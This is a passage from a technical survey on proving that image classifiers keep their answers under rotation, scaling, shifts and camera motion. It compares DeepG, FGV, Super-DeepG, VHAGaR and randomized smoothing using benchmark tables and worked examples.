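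2. Limit the error. The program looks for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the true pixel value anywhere in the range. It calculates this error at the midpoint of an interval. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the error, the error elsewhere in the interval can be larger by at most L times half the interval's width. The program keeps splitting the interval with the highest limit until it knows the largest error to within a tolerance ε. With ε = 0.02, it finds that the largest error lies between 0.08 and 0.10.
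3. Shift the line. Lowering it by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the true value at every angle.

The program derives the upper line in the same way and repeats the procedure for every pixel. At φ = 0.1, the shifted line guarantees a value of at least 0.88. A single interval for the whole range could have a lower bound no higher than 0.44, because the pixel falls to that value at φ = 0.7.

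The second step resembles the slope-limited search of Ruan and colleagues, but they applied it to a network's scores, for which they could only estimate the constant. DeepG applies it to the formula for a pixel, where a valid constant is easy to derive. As the image rotates, a pixel at distance r from the centre moves through the old image at r pixels per radian. Bilinear interpolation changes by at most 1 per pixel of movement in each of the two directions, so the pixel's value can't change faster than √2 · r per radian. For the corner of a 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image, this is 27 per radian. DeepG calculates tighter limits for each pixel and interval. The lines are therefore valid whatever random samples are chosen, though the samples affect how close the lines are to the curve. Balunović and colleagues also prove that, with more samples and a smaller ε, the lines approach the pair enclosing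 the smallest possible area.

"Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks" compares DeepG with intervals on 100 test images per dataset, using the same splits of the range and the same verifier, DeepPoly, for both. It also tests each image against an attack that tries 100 random transformations. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the images on which the attack succeeded and those DeepG proved robust.

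| Range | Failure found (%) | Proved with intervals (%) | Proved with DeepG (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast and brightness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
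| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast and brightness | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 41.8 |

When CIFAR-10 images are rotated, almost every image has either a proof that no rotation in the range changes the network's answer or a known failure. When several transformations are combined, far more images have neither, even over much narrower ranges.

These percentages leave out images that the network misclassifies without any transformation. DeepG's 87.8% appears twice in the table, but the MNIST network had classified 98 of the 100 images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network only 74. Certified accuracy counts all images, so it is 86% for MNIST and 65% for CIFAR-10. It differs even more between two deeper CIFAR-10 networks that Balunović and colleagues tested with rotations of up to 2 degrees. DeepG certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images for the first network and 82.2% for the second.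 The first classifies 83.8% of the test images correctly and the second only 40.2%, so their certified accuracies are roughly 76% and 33%. The verifier took 528 seconds per image for the first network and 1,652 for the second, while calculating the lines took about 25 seconds.

### Bounding each operation separately

Semantify-NN, the tool Mohapatra and colleagues used to prove minimal angles, instead expresses the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The extended network takes the angle as its input rather than the image, so an existing verifier designed for norm bounds can treat a range of angles like any other range of inputs.

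The weakness is that the verifier then encloses every operation separately, including the sine and cosine, and the absolute values and maximum in the interpolation formula. Each enclosure adds some slack, and later operations magnify it. DeepG avoids this by treating the path from angle to pixel value as a single function. To compare the two approaches, Balunović and colleagues wrote their own linear bounds for each operation. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, these bounds verified 14% of the images, compared with 90% for DeepG. For scaling by up to 4%, they verified 23%, compared with 75%.

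### FGV and training for provability

Yang and colleagues returned to intervals and made them fast enough to split the range very finely. The interpolation weights do not depend on the picture, so their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) calculates the range of every weight once per interval of angles and reuses it for thousands of images at a time on a graphics processor. More than 99% of the weights are usually zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero ones. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, it divides the range into 240 intervals of a quarter of a degree and takes 0.00045 seconds per image, compared with 19 seconds for DeepG on the same machine.

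This speed also makes it possible to use the verifier during training. In Certified Geometric Training (CGT), each step draws a random angle θ and a small interval around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν. FGV calculates worst-case scores for this interval, which consist of the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all others. The training loss is

w · ℓ(scores at θ) + (1 − w) · ℓ(worst-case scores from θ − ν to θ + ν)

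where ℓ is the usual classification loss. The weight w starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify, and falls to 0.5. Since θ changes from step to step, the small intervals eventually cover the whole range.

The comparison below applies DeepG to networks trained with transformed images and adversarial pixel changes, and FGV to networks trained with CGT. Certified accuracy is calculated over 100 images for DeepG and all 10,000 test images for FGV.

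| Range | Accuracy, DeepG's network (%) | Certified by DeepG (%) | Accuracy, CGT network (%) | Certified by FGV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1 | 86.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels | 99.1 | 77.0 | 99.2 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast and brightness | 99.3 | 34.0 | 99.1 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2 | 65.0 | 80.5 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast and brightness | 73.2 | 43.0 | 71.3 | 42.3 |

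The largest gain is on the MNIST combination that includes scaling, where certified accuracy rises from 34% to almost 93%. The two approaches are close on CIFAR-10. On the 100 images that DeepG used, FGV certified 65% under rotation and 49% under the combination.

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. For zoom factors between 0.98 and 1.02, the better of two networks had an ordinary accuracy of 33.1% and a certified accuracy of 21.3%. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, the figures were 32.2% and 17.4%.

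The method also works for networks that predict a number instead of a class. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image, then calculated how far the prediction could move when the image rotates by up to 2 degrees. The calculated span averaged 5.43 degrees for a network trained with CGT. For one trained without it, the span was 180 degrees, which covers every possible steering angle. The ordinary errors of the two networks were similar, at 5.36 and 6.07 degrees. The 180-degree span means that the intervals could not prove any useful limit for the second network, but it doesn't show how much that network's predictions actually change when the image is tilted.

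### Bent lines

A straight line fits poorly when a pixel brightens and darkens again within the range. Suppose a white stripe one pixel wide passes over a pixel as the image shifts from d = −1 to d = 1. The pixel's value is 1 − |d|, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The best straight-line upper bound is the constant 1, and the best lower bound is 0, so the region between them has an area of 2. Using two upper bounds, 1 + d and 1 − d, fits the peak exactly and halves the area to 1.

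Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) construct such bounds in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, usually with two lines above and two below. They fit each line to its own part of the range and then shift the lines as DeepG does. The region between the upper and lower lines has to stay convex, meaning it has no dents, so no lower line in the example can follow the peak upwards. Half the excess area therefore remains however many lines the program uses.

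Batten and colleagues wanted to avoid splitting the range, because each part requires another run of the verifier. They tested 50 MNIST images with a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programs, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. For a convolutional network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, using bent lines instead of single lines raised the share of images with proofs from 20% to 48%. For scaling by a factor of up to 1.3, the share rose from 0% to 10%.

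One of DeepG's own tests applies rotations of up to 2 degrees and shear of up to 2% to the inputs of a CIFAR-10 network. On this test, verification with bent lines proved 66.0% of the correctly classified images robust, compared with DeepG's 54.2%. Single lines with the same verifier reached 65.0%, so almost all of the gain came from using a more exact verifier and constraining pixel values to lie between 0 and 1.

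### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues kept DeepG's straight lines and replaced its two slow steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula replaces the linear program. The best lower line always touches at least one sampled point, since otherwise it could be raised. Super-DeepG therefore tries a line through each sample in turn. For the first sample in DeepG's example, at the angle 0.1, the slopes to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the first sample must not be flatter than −0.9, or it would pass above the last sample. All the other samples lie to the right, so the flattest allowed slope fits best and gives 1.07 − 0.90φ, the same line that the linear program found. After trying every sample, of which ten are usually enough, Super-DeepG keeps the line with the smallest average gap.

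The second formula replaces the repeated splitting. Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal parts from the start, calculates the error at all the midpoints together, and adds the largest possible change within half a part. To match a tolerance of ε, N must be at least L times the width of the range divided by 2ε. For a range of 1 degree (0.0175 radians), an L of 29 per radian and a tolerance of 0.001, about 250 parts are enough.

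Cohen and colleagues tested DeepG and Super-DeepG on the first 100 images of each test set. DeepG could not handle the Tiny ImageNet network. The published scaling ranges, such as −2 to 2, are in per cent, because the settings give the width of that range as 0.04. The table converts them to zoom factors.

| Range | Correct without transformation (%) | Certified by DeepG (%) | Certified by Super-DeepG (%) | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
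|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 98 | 98 | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,390 | 1.90 |
| MNIST, zoom 0.98 to 1.02 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 4.25 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, zoom 0.99 to 1.01 | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248 | 0.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59 | – | 18 | – | 3.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet, zoom 0.98 to 1.02 | 59 | – | 36 | – | 4.34 |

In the first row, worst-case accuracy on the 100 images is exactly 98%, because every image that the network classifies correctly upright is also proven to be classified correctly at all angles up to 30 degrees.

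The scaling ranges are very narrow. Enlarging an MNIST digit by 2% moves even the outermost rows and columns by only about a quarter of a pixel, and the CIFAR-10 range moves them even less. By comparison, the searches for worst-case zoom on CIFAR-10 covered factors from 0.7 to 1.3. The widest scaling ranges in the proofs above are DeepG's ±20% on Fashion-MNIST and the factor of up to 1.3 in Batten and colleagues' tests, where only 10% of the images had a proof.

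Part of this speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on the CIFAR-10 rotation test with faster hardware, and Super-DeepG is still about 40 times as fast as that.

Super-DeepG was fast enough to split the range more finely, which mattered more than the shape of the bounds. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the images and the bent lines of Batten and colleagues certified 91%. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98%, in a fraction of the time the bent lines had needed for 6-degree pieces.

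Combinations of transformations still require a lot of computation, since splitting each parameter's range into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells for two parameters and more than 15 million for three. Cohen and colleagues extended the formulas to any number of parameters, but their experiments test rotation, scaling and shear one at a time, and shifts in two directions. They do not test rotation and scaling together, a combination that hand-held cameras routinely produce.

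### What a missing proof means

The network's answer may stay the same across the whole range even when a method fails to prove it. Cohen and colleagues proved this for 12 more MNIST images when they reduced the pieces from 6 degrees to 1, using the same network and images. DeepG's tolerance, ε, can have an even larger effect. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, Balunović and colleagues obtained proofs for 54.8% of the images with ε = 0.1 and 96.5% with ε = 0.01. The smaller tolerance took a tenth of a second longer.

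The share of images certified also depends on the verifier. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without CGT, FGV certified 23% of the images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and making its intervals ten times narrower did not increase that share. Super-DeepG certified 65% for the same network. Someone using only FGV might have concluded that most images were vulnerable.

Some cases stay undecided because the program runs out of time. For the convolutional network that Batten and colleagues tested under rotation, the program using single lines proved that the answer doesn't change for 20% of the images and found counterexamples for 2%. The other 78% were still undecided after 30 minutes.

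A verifier's counterexample establishes a failure only if it is an actual transformed image that the network misclassifies. For a two-layer network and rotations of up to 5 degrees, Batten and colleagues report proofs for 26% of the images and counterexamples for 74% with single lines, and proofs for 28% and counterexamples for 72% with bent lines. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least one image had a counterexample with single lines but a proof with bent lines. That counterexample must have been an image inside the looser single-line region that was not a rotated copy of the original.

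Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how easy a network is to analyse. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues compared a network trained on shifted images with one trained on both shifted images and adversarial pixel changes. Random attacks succeeded on similar shares of the images, 4% for the first network and 1% for the second, but DeepG certified 46.5% for the first and 77.0% for the second. The enclosing region contains shifted images with some added noise, and a network that tolerates noise is more likely to give the same answer throughout it. Training against pixel changes alone helped much less. DeepG certified 20.2% of the images for a network trained this way, compared with 12.0% for one with standard training, and random attacks on the former still succeeded on 45.5%.

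Comparing networks is only fair if the verifier, the splits and the tolerance are the same, and even then the comparison favours networks that the verifier can analyse more precisely. Reporting certified accuracy alongside the result of a search for transformations that change the answer shows how many images remain undecided. In the third row of DeepG's table, the true share of safe images is between 34% and 100%.

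### Camera motion and a runway classifier

Rotating a picture in its own plane corresponds to a camera rolling about its line of sight. When a camera turns sideways or moves, perspective also changes the shape of what it sees. For a flat object such as a traffic sign or a road surface, a homography describes the change exactly. It maps the old position (u₀, v₀) to

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

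and v has the same denominator. For rotation, scaling, shifts and shear, the denominator is 1. In a homography it varies across the image, which makes nearer parts of the object appear larger. Moving a camera forward over a road is therefore not the same as zooming in, and a proof for a range of zoom factors does not cover it.

Durand and colleagues extended the method of Batten and colleagues to homographies. The main obstacle is that the denominator in the formula for a pixel's position can reach zero, in which case the position goes to infinity and no Lipschitz constant exists. For sideways turns, they found that this happens only at angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they tested. They then derived formulas for the steepest slope under each of six camera motions and passed the resulting piecewise linear bounds to the same complete verifier.

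For an MNIST network and sideways turns (yaw), the share of 100 images with a proof fell quickly as the range grew.

| Largest yaw angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved (%) | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 |

The share of images with proofs was 5% for tilts up or down (pitch) of up to 5 degrees and 61% for roll. For a CIFAR-10 network, 10% of the images had proofs under pitch, 7% under yaw and 69% under roll. For a traffic-sign network, no images had proofs under any of the six motions.

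The evidence does not fully support Durand and colleagues' interpretation of these results as systematic weaknesses of the networks. They mention that the usual remedy for loose bounds is to divide a wide range into smaller pieces, and the experiments of Cohen and colleagues show how many proofs this can add. The 0% at 10 degrees may therefore reflect the width of the range as much as the network. With traffic signs, 178 runs of the verifier timed out. Searching for camera angles that fool the networks would show which of the unproved images are actually vulnerable.

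The last test used a classifier that decides from a camera image whether the runway is visible, which helps a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its developers had trained it on LARD, a dataset of runway images, without any measures to make it robust. Only 16% of the test images had a proof that the answer stays the same for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% had one for rotations of up to 1 degree. Both ranges are tiny compared with the movements of an aircraft on approach.

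Durand and colleagues chose this task for its low criticality, which they say follows current aviation safety recommendations. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance for machine-learning applications. They also argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees for the situations a system can be expected to meet in operation. On this view, the range of angles in a proof has to come from how the aircraft flies and how firmly the camera is mounted, rather than from what is convenient to verify.

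A proof about computed images also differs from one about real camera views. When software simulates turning the camera, it fills the edge of the frame with padding, whereas a real camera would record new parts of the scene. Nearby objects may also hide others as the camera moves, which a homography of a flat surface leaves out. Super-DeepG so far handles only classifiers, but Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to extend it next to networks that locate the runway in the image. The correct output of such a network moves with the picture, so a proof has to show that the predicted position follows the runway.

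## Measures that hold for every input

A proof for one runway photograph does not cover the next photograph that the camera takes. The bound Φ_m of Cheng and colleagues has no such gap, because it holds for every input that the network classifies with enough confidence. The counterpart for rotation is the smallest angle at which any such input can lose its class. If s_j(x) is the score of class j at image x before softmax, and α is the confidence factor as before, then

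Θ_m(α) = the smallest |θ| for which some image x satisfies both conditions:

- s_m(x) ≥ s_j(x) + ln α for every other class j
- s_j(g_x(θ)) ≥ s_m(g_x(θ)) for at least one other class j

Θ_m is the smallest minimal angle among all confident images, so a single confident image that fails at 9 degrees shows that Θ_m is at most 9 degrees. Proving a lower bound is much harder, because it requires ruling out failures below the bound for every confident image. For scaling, |ln κ| replaces |θ|.

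### Two unknowns multiplied

Φ_m fits into a mixed-integer program because the unknown change is added to the unknown image, and a sum is linear. Rotation combines its two unknowns differently. Number the pixels of a 3 by 3 image row by row, so that x₅ is the centre, x₆ the pixel to its right, x₂ the one above it and x₃ the top right corner. After a clockwise rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, bilinear interpolation gives the pixel to the right of the centre the value

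y₆ = cos θ (1 − sin θ) · x₆ + (1 − cos θ)(1 − sin θ) · x₅ + cos θ sin θ · x₃ + (1 − cos θ) sin θ · x₂

If the image is known, this is a curve in θ, which the methods for single images enclose between straight lines. When the angle is known instead, the sines and cosines are constants. At 10 degrees, for example, y₆ = 0.814x₆ + 0.013x₅ + 0.171x₃ + 0.003x₂. The weights for all nine new pixels form a 9 by 9 matrix W, so the rotated image is Wx. A mixed-integer program can then contain two copies of the network, one receiving x and the other Wx, with all pixels of x unknown. The same method works for any fixed zoom factor.

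If both the image and the angle are unknown, the first term of y₆ is an unknown weight times an unknown pixel value, which no linear constraint can express.

A simple classifier shows what Θ_m looks like when it can be calculated by hand. Suppose the score for "horizontal stroke" exceeds the score for "vertical stroke" by x₄ + x₆ − x₂ − x₈, the two pixels beside the centre minus the two above and below it. Working out the four rotated pixels gives a new lead of

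(cos θ − sin θ)(x₄ + x₆ − x₂ − x₈) + sin θ cos θ (x₃ + x₇ − x₁ − x₉)

The image most vulnerable to clockwise rotation has white pixels at the top left and bottom right, black pixels in the other two corners, and a lead of exactly ln α. It is a diagonal stroke that the classifier only just labels horizontal, and turning it clockwise makes it more vertical. Its classification changes at the angle θ where (cos θ − sin θ) · ln α = 2 sin θ cos θ. This angle is 2.6 degrees for α = 1.1, 14.8 degrees for α = 2 and 27.6 degrees for α = 7. For anticlockwise rotation, the most vulnerable image is a stroke along the other diagonal, and the angles are the same.

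This classifier's lead is at most 2 on any image, which corresponds to α = 7.39. For any higher α, no input counts as confident and Θ_m is undefined. Cheng and colleagues note that their program becomes infeasible in the same way. A verifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" would output "safe" here, although the guarantee covers no inputs.

### Limits from above and below

Solving the fixed-angle program for a list of angles gives an upper limit on Θ_m. For the stroke classifier at α = 1.1, the program finds no failing image at 1 or 2 degrees but finds one at 3 degrees, so Θ_m is at most 3 degrees. These results do not make 2 degrees a lower limit, because an image could fail at an angle between 1 and 2 degrees. A list can cover every angle only if the rotation program copies the nearest old pixel instead of averaging. A 3 by 3 image then has five different matrices W between 0 and 90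 degrees, so solving five programs would check every image at every angle in that range.

For bilinear interpolation, a lower limit could come from a construction that combines known techniques. It divides the range of angles into short intervals and calculates the lowest and highest value, l and h, that each weight w takes within an interval. It then replaces every product w · x, where the pixel value x lies between 0 and 1, by a new variable z with the constraints

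- z ≥ l · x and z ≤ h · x
- z ≥ h · x + w − h and z ≤ l · x + w − l

These four linear constraints are the standard relaxation of a product, known as the McCormick envelope, and the true product always satisfies them. If the program has no solution, no confident image fails at any angle in the interval. If it has one, the solution may be spurious, so the interval has to be split further.

For the stroke classifier at α = 1.1, the first pair of constraints is enough to bound Θ_m without the exact formula. Treating 0 to 2 degrees as one interval allows a lead as low as −0.047, which doesn't rule out a failure. Splitting the range into four half-degree intervals raises the lowest possible lead to 0.005, so no confident image fails up to 2 degrees. Since there is a failure at 3 degrees, Θ_m is between 2 and 3 degrees.

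It is doubtful that the construction would work for a network of useful size. Every interval needs its own program with two copies of the network, and the relaxation lets each weight vary separately even though one angle determines them all. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) warns that passing bounds through an image-to-image transformation often gives loose or uninformative results, even in proofs for single images.

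### VHAGaR

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen fix the change and search for a confidence level instead of an angle. Their program, VHAGaR, looks for the lowest confidence δ such that every image with a lead of at least δ keeps its class. They call this the minimal globally robust bound. For the stroke classifier and a rotation by 10 degrees, the bound is 0.42, or 21% of the largest possible lead. For a rotation by 1 degree, it is about 2% of the largest possible lead.

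VHAGaR searches for the largest lead among all images that the change pushes out of their class. Each failing image that the solver finds raises the lower bound on this lead, and each part of the search that it rules out can reduce the upper bound. If the user stops the program early, the guarantee still holds for all images with a lead above the upper bound.

The relation between the two copies of the network depends on the change:

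- For a shift by whole pixels, each new pixel equals the old pixel at the shifted position, or 0 if that position lies outside the image. VHAGaR can search a whole range of shifts.
- For occlusion, the pixels inside a square become 0 and all others stay the same.
- For rotation, each new pixel is the bilinear average at the rotated position, or 0 outside the image. The program accepts only a single angle, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen attribute to the complexity of the rotation algorithm.

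VHAGaR does not support enlarging or shrinking the image content, but it does support scaling intensity by an unknown factor. It passes the resulting products of unknowns to the solver as quadratic constraints, which can make the problem much harder. On a network with only 20 neurons, adding an unknown brightness of up to 0.25 took 0.1 minutes, while multiplying by an unknown factor between 1 and 1.5 reached the three-hour limit without an exact answer.

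Using equalities between the two copies avoids much of the computation. If a 4 by 4 image loses its top left pixel and each of four neurons takes a different quarter of the image as input, three of the neurons have the same output in both copies and need only one 0-or-1 variable each instead of two. For shifts, VHAGaR matches a neuron in one copy with the shifted neuron in the other. On an MNIST network with 550 neurons, the solver took 0.9 minutes to analyze the blackening of a 3 by 3 square with such equalities and reached the time limit without them.

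The table gives results for convolutional networks. Each percentage is a share of the highest lead that any input can reach, averaged over pairs of an original class and a wrong class. The fourth column gives the highest lead of any image in the dataset. The fifth gives the highest lead of any dataset image that the change moved into the wrong class, in a test of 70,000 images.

| Network | Change | Bound for all inputs (%) | Highest in dataset (%) | Highest that failed in dataset (%) | Time (min) |
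|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 1° | 71–74 | 30 | 8 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80–81 | 30 | 11 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93 | 30 | 19 | 3.8 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Rotation by 1° | 59–61 | 42 | 10 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 79 | 42 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 1° | 80–81 | 46 | 6 | 5.0 |
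| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 89 | 46 | 11 | 2.1 |

The program is fast when the angle is fixed. On the smaller MNIST network, it took almost three hours when every pixel could change by up to 0.1, probably because it had to search over 784 unknown changes, whereas a fixed rotation has none. The networks are still small compared with those of Tjeng and colleagues, who verified properties around single images for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Unlike their method, a global program has to encode each ReLU twice.

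But the guarantees are almost useless in practice. For the smaller MNIST network, the guarantee for a 1-degree rotation requires at least 74% of the highest possible lead, while the most confident real digit reaches 30%. On these averages, the guarantee covers no digit in the dataset. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high bounds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive, because people can't see such changes.

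Fine-grained noise may explain the high bounds. Rotating a 28 by 28 image by 1 degree moves the corner pixels by a third of a pixel, which changes their values considerably if neighbouring pixels alternate between black and white. The rotation may also contain an error. The formula printed in the paper swaps rows and columns at 0 degrees, so it mirrors the image along its diagonal instead of leaving it unchanged. If the program uses the same formula, the reported bounds are for mirrored images, which would help to explain why the bounds for 1 degree are so close to those for 10. The formula cannot fully explain the high bounds, since shifts do not use it and their bounds are even higher.

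Two global verifiers from 2026 address changes to pixel values rather than movements of content. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that a network's output changes by at most δ whenever no input value changes by more than ε. If this holds for every class score, such a change cannot overturn a lead of more than 2δ. Their program compares two copies of the network, one for each input. It tracks the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies and treats positive and negative differences as separate cases. Athavale and colleagues also follow such differences through the network. Both methods benefit from the small difference at every pixel. A rotation can turn a white pixel black, so the same techniques would probably help less with rotations.

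### Images that mean nothing

Measures that hold for every input also cover meaningless images, which can affect the result greatly. In the table, a 10-degree rotation can overturn a lead of about 80% of the maximum on some input to the smaller MNIST network. Among the real digits that this rotation moved into a given wrong class, the largest lead was only 11% of the maximum. The inputs that determine the global bound are evidently unlike the digits in the dataset.

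The confidence factor α excludes borderline images, but it does not exclude noise that the network classifies more confidently than any real digit. In VHAGaR's rotation results, a threshold high enough to exclude all vulnerable noise also excludes the real digits.

Athavale and colleagues relax the condition differently, with a symmetric definition that counts a change of class as a failure only if the network is confident both before and after it. This suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person. For the stroke classifier at α = 1.1, the smallest harmful angle would rise from 2.6 to 5.2 degrees. On a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, their program proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds at a confidence of 0.9 and a permitted change of 0.01, but timed out on the original property. Noise images that the network classifies confidently remain a problem,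 because a rotation may turn one into another.

Since no formal description of meaningful images exists, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen treat the set of all confident inputs as a superset of the meaningful ones. A guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one, so including noise can make the result too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The bound is therefore sound, but it may not be a useful measure, because two networks could differ greatly in how they handle rotated digits and still have the same bound because of how they handle noise.

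A learned model of the images could replace the missing description. One such model is a generator, a network trained on real examples to turn a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). If the program searches over z instead of x, it covers only images that the generator can produce. A ReLU generator fits into the same mixed-integer program, and at a fixed angle the rotated image W · G(z) adds no products of variables. But the program must also encode every neuron in the generator, and the guarantee does not extend to real digits that the generator cannot produce. The generator may also produce some meaningless images.

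The remaining option is to replace the claim about every input with a statistical one. If a share p of all digits failed, the chance that n randomly drawn digits all pass would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if a verifier proves that a network classifies each of 100 randomly drawn digits correctly at every angle up to 30 degrees, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3% of all digits fail within this range. Ten thousand such proofs without a failure would lower the limit to 0.03%. The claim holds only for digits from the same source as the sample, so a new scanner or a different group of writers would require a new test.

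## Guarantees from voting over randomly transformed copies

Sampling can also give a guarantee about a single image if a vote replaces the network's single answer. Randomized smoothing alters an image at random many times, runs the network on every altered copy and returns the class with the most votes. If the original image changes slightly, the mix of possible copies stays nearly the same, so the vote can't change much. This argument doesn't depend on the network's layers or weights, so it works for networks of any size. Papers on the method call the original network the base classifier and the voting system the smoothed classifier.

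### The radius for pixel noise

In the standard version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), every pixel of every copy receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, restate its guarantee. Let p_A be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the winning class, and p_B an upper limit on the share of any other class. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change to the image with an L2 norm below

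r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. If the winning class has a vote share of 0.9, no other class can have more than 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 1.28σ. The radius is 0.25σ for a vote share of 0.6 and 2.33σ for a vote share of 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of errors. Along a single direction of the noise, a base classifier with a vote share of 0.9 might give the winning class for all values up to 1.28σ and another class beyond. Moving the image by a distance δ towards this border lowers the vote share to Φ(1.28 − δ/σ), which reaches one half at δ = 1.28σ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, shows that no other arrangement of errors with the same total probability lowers the vote share more for the same shift.

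Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so the program estimates them. It picks the likely winning class from a small batch of copies, counts votes for that class in a larger batch, and calculates a lower limit on the true share, with a small chosen probability of error. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for the class and this probability is 0.001, the lower limit is 0.890 and the radius shrinks from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. The number of copies also caps the radius, at 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, even when the vote is unanimous.

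With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.64. For the white bar, this covers a rotation of only about 1 degree, so a guarantee from pixel noise alone has the same weakness as any other norm bound.

### Noise on the angle

Fischer and colleagues proved that the same formula holds when the noise acts on a transformation parameter, and the radius is then in the units of that parameter. Suppose the program rotates each copy by a random angle with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and 90% of the copies vote for one class. The vote cannot change if the image rotates by less than 12.8 degrees. For scaling, the program should add the noise to ln κ, because zoom factors multiply and their logarithms add. A standard deviation of 0.1 and the same vote share guarantee that the answer stays the same for zoom factors from 0.88 to 1.14.

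The proof requires that rotating an image by γ and then by a random angle β give exactly the same picture as rotating it once by γ + β. An earlier rotation then moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to γ, just as a change to the pixels moves the centre of the pixel noise. Ideal rotations about a fixed centre have this property, and so do ideal scalings, but rotations combined with shifts do not. One guarantee can cover both rotation and scaling, because their order makes no difference. With standard deviations of 10 degrees for the angle and 0.1 for the logarithm of the scale factor, and a vote share of 0.9, the answer stays the same under a rotation by θ degrees and a scaling by a factor κ whenever (θ/10)² + (ln κ/0.1)² is below 1.28².

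Rotations of pixel images do not combine exactly, because each one requires interpolation. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees blurs it twice and gives a different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. The smoothed classifier rotates every input before voting, so the voting copies of an already tilted picture have been interpolated twice, while those of the upright original have been interpolated only once. The two votes are therefore taken over different sets of images, and the formula no longer applies.

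Fischer and colleagues first tested voting while ignoring this problem. For each picture, they searched 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees for the worst one, then took a vote over the classifier's predictions on 1,000 randomly rotated copies. The vote raised accuracy on the attacked pictures from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. Without a guarantee, these figures are weak evidence of worst-case accuracy, especially since the attack chose rotations that fool the base classifier and not the vote.

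### A second vote to absorb the interpolation error

Their repair puts one vote inside another. Write T_β(x) for image x after rotation by β and interpolation. The interpolation error is

ε = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x)

Suppose the L2 norm of the error never exceeds some number E. If the classifier that judges each rotated copy gives the same answer for every image within L2 distance E of that copy, the error can't change the copy's vote, and the radius for angles holds again. Ordinary smoothing with pixel noise produces such a classifier. The program therefore makes randomly rotated copies of the image, classifies each copy by a vote over many noisy versions of it, and then takes a vote over the copies to get the final answer.

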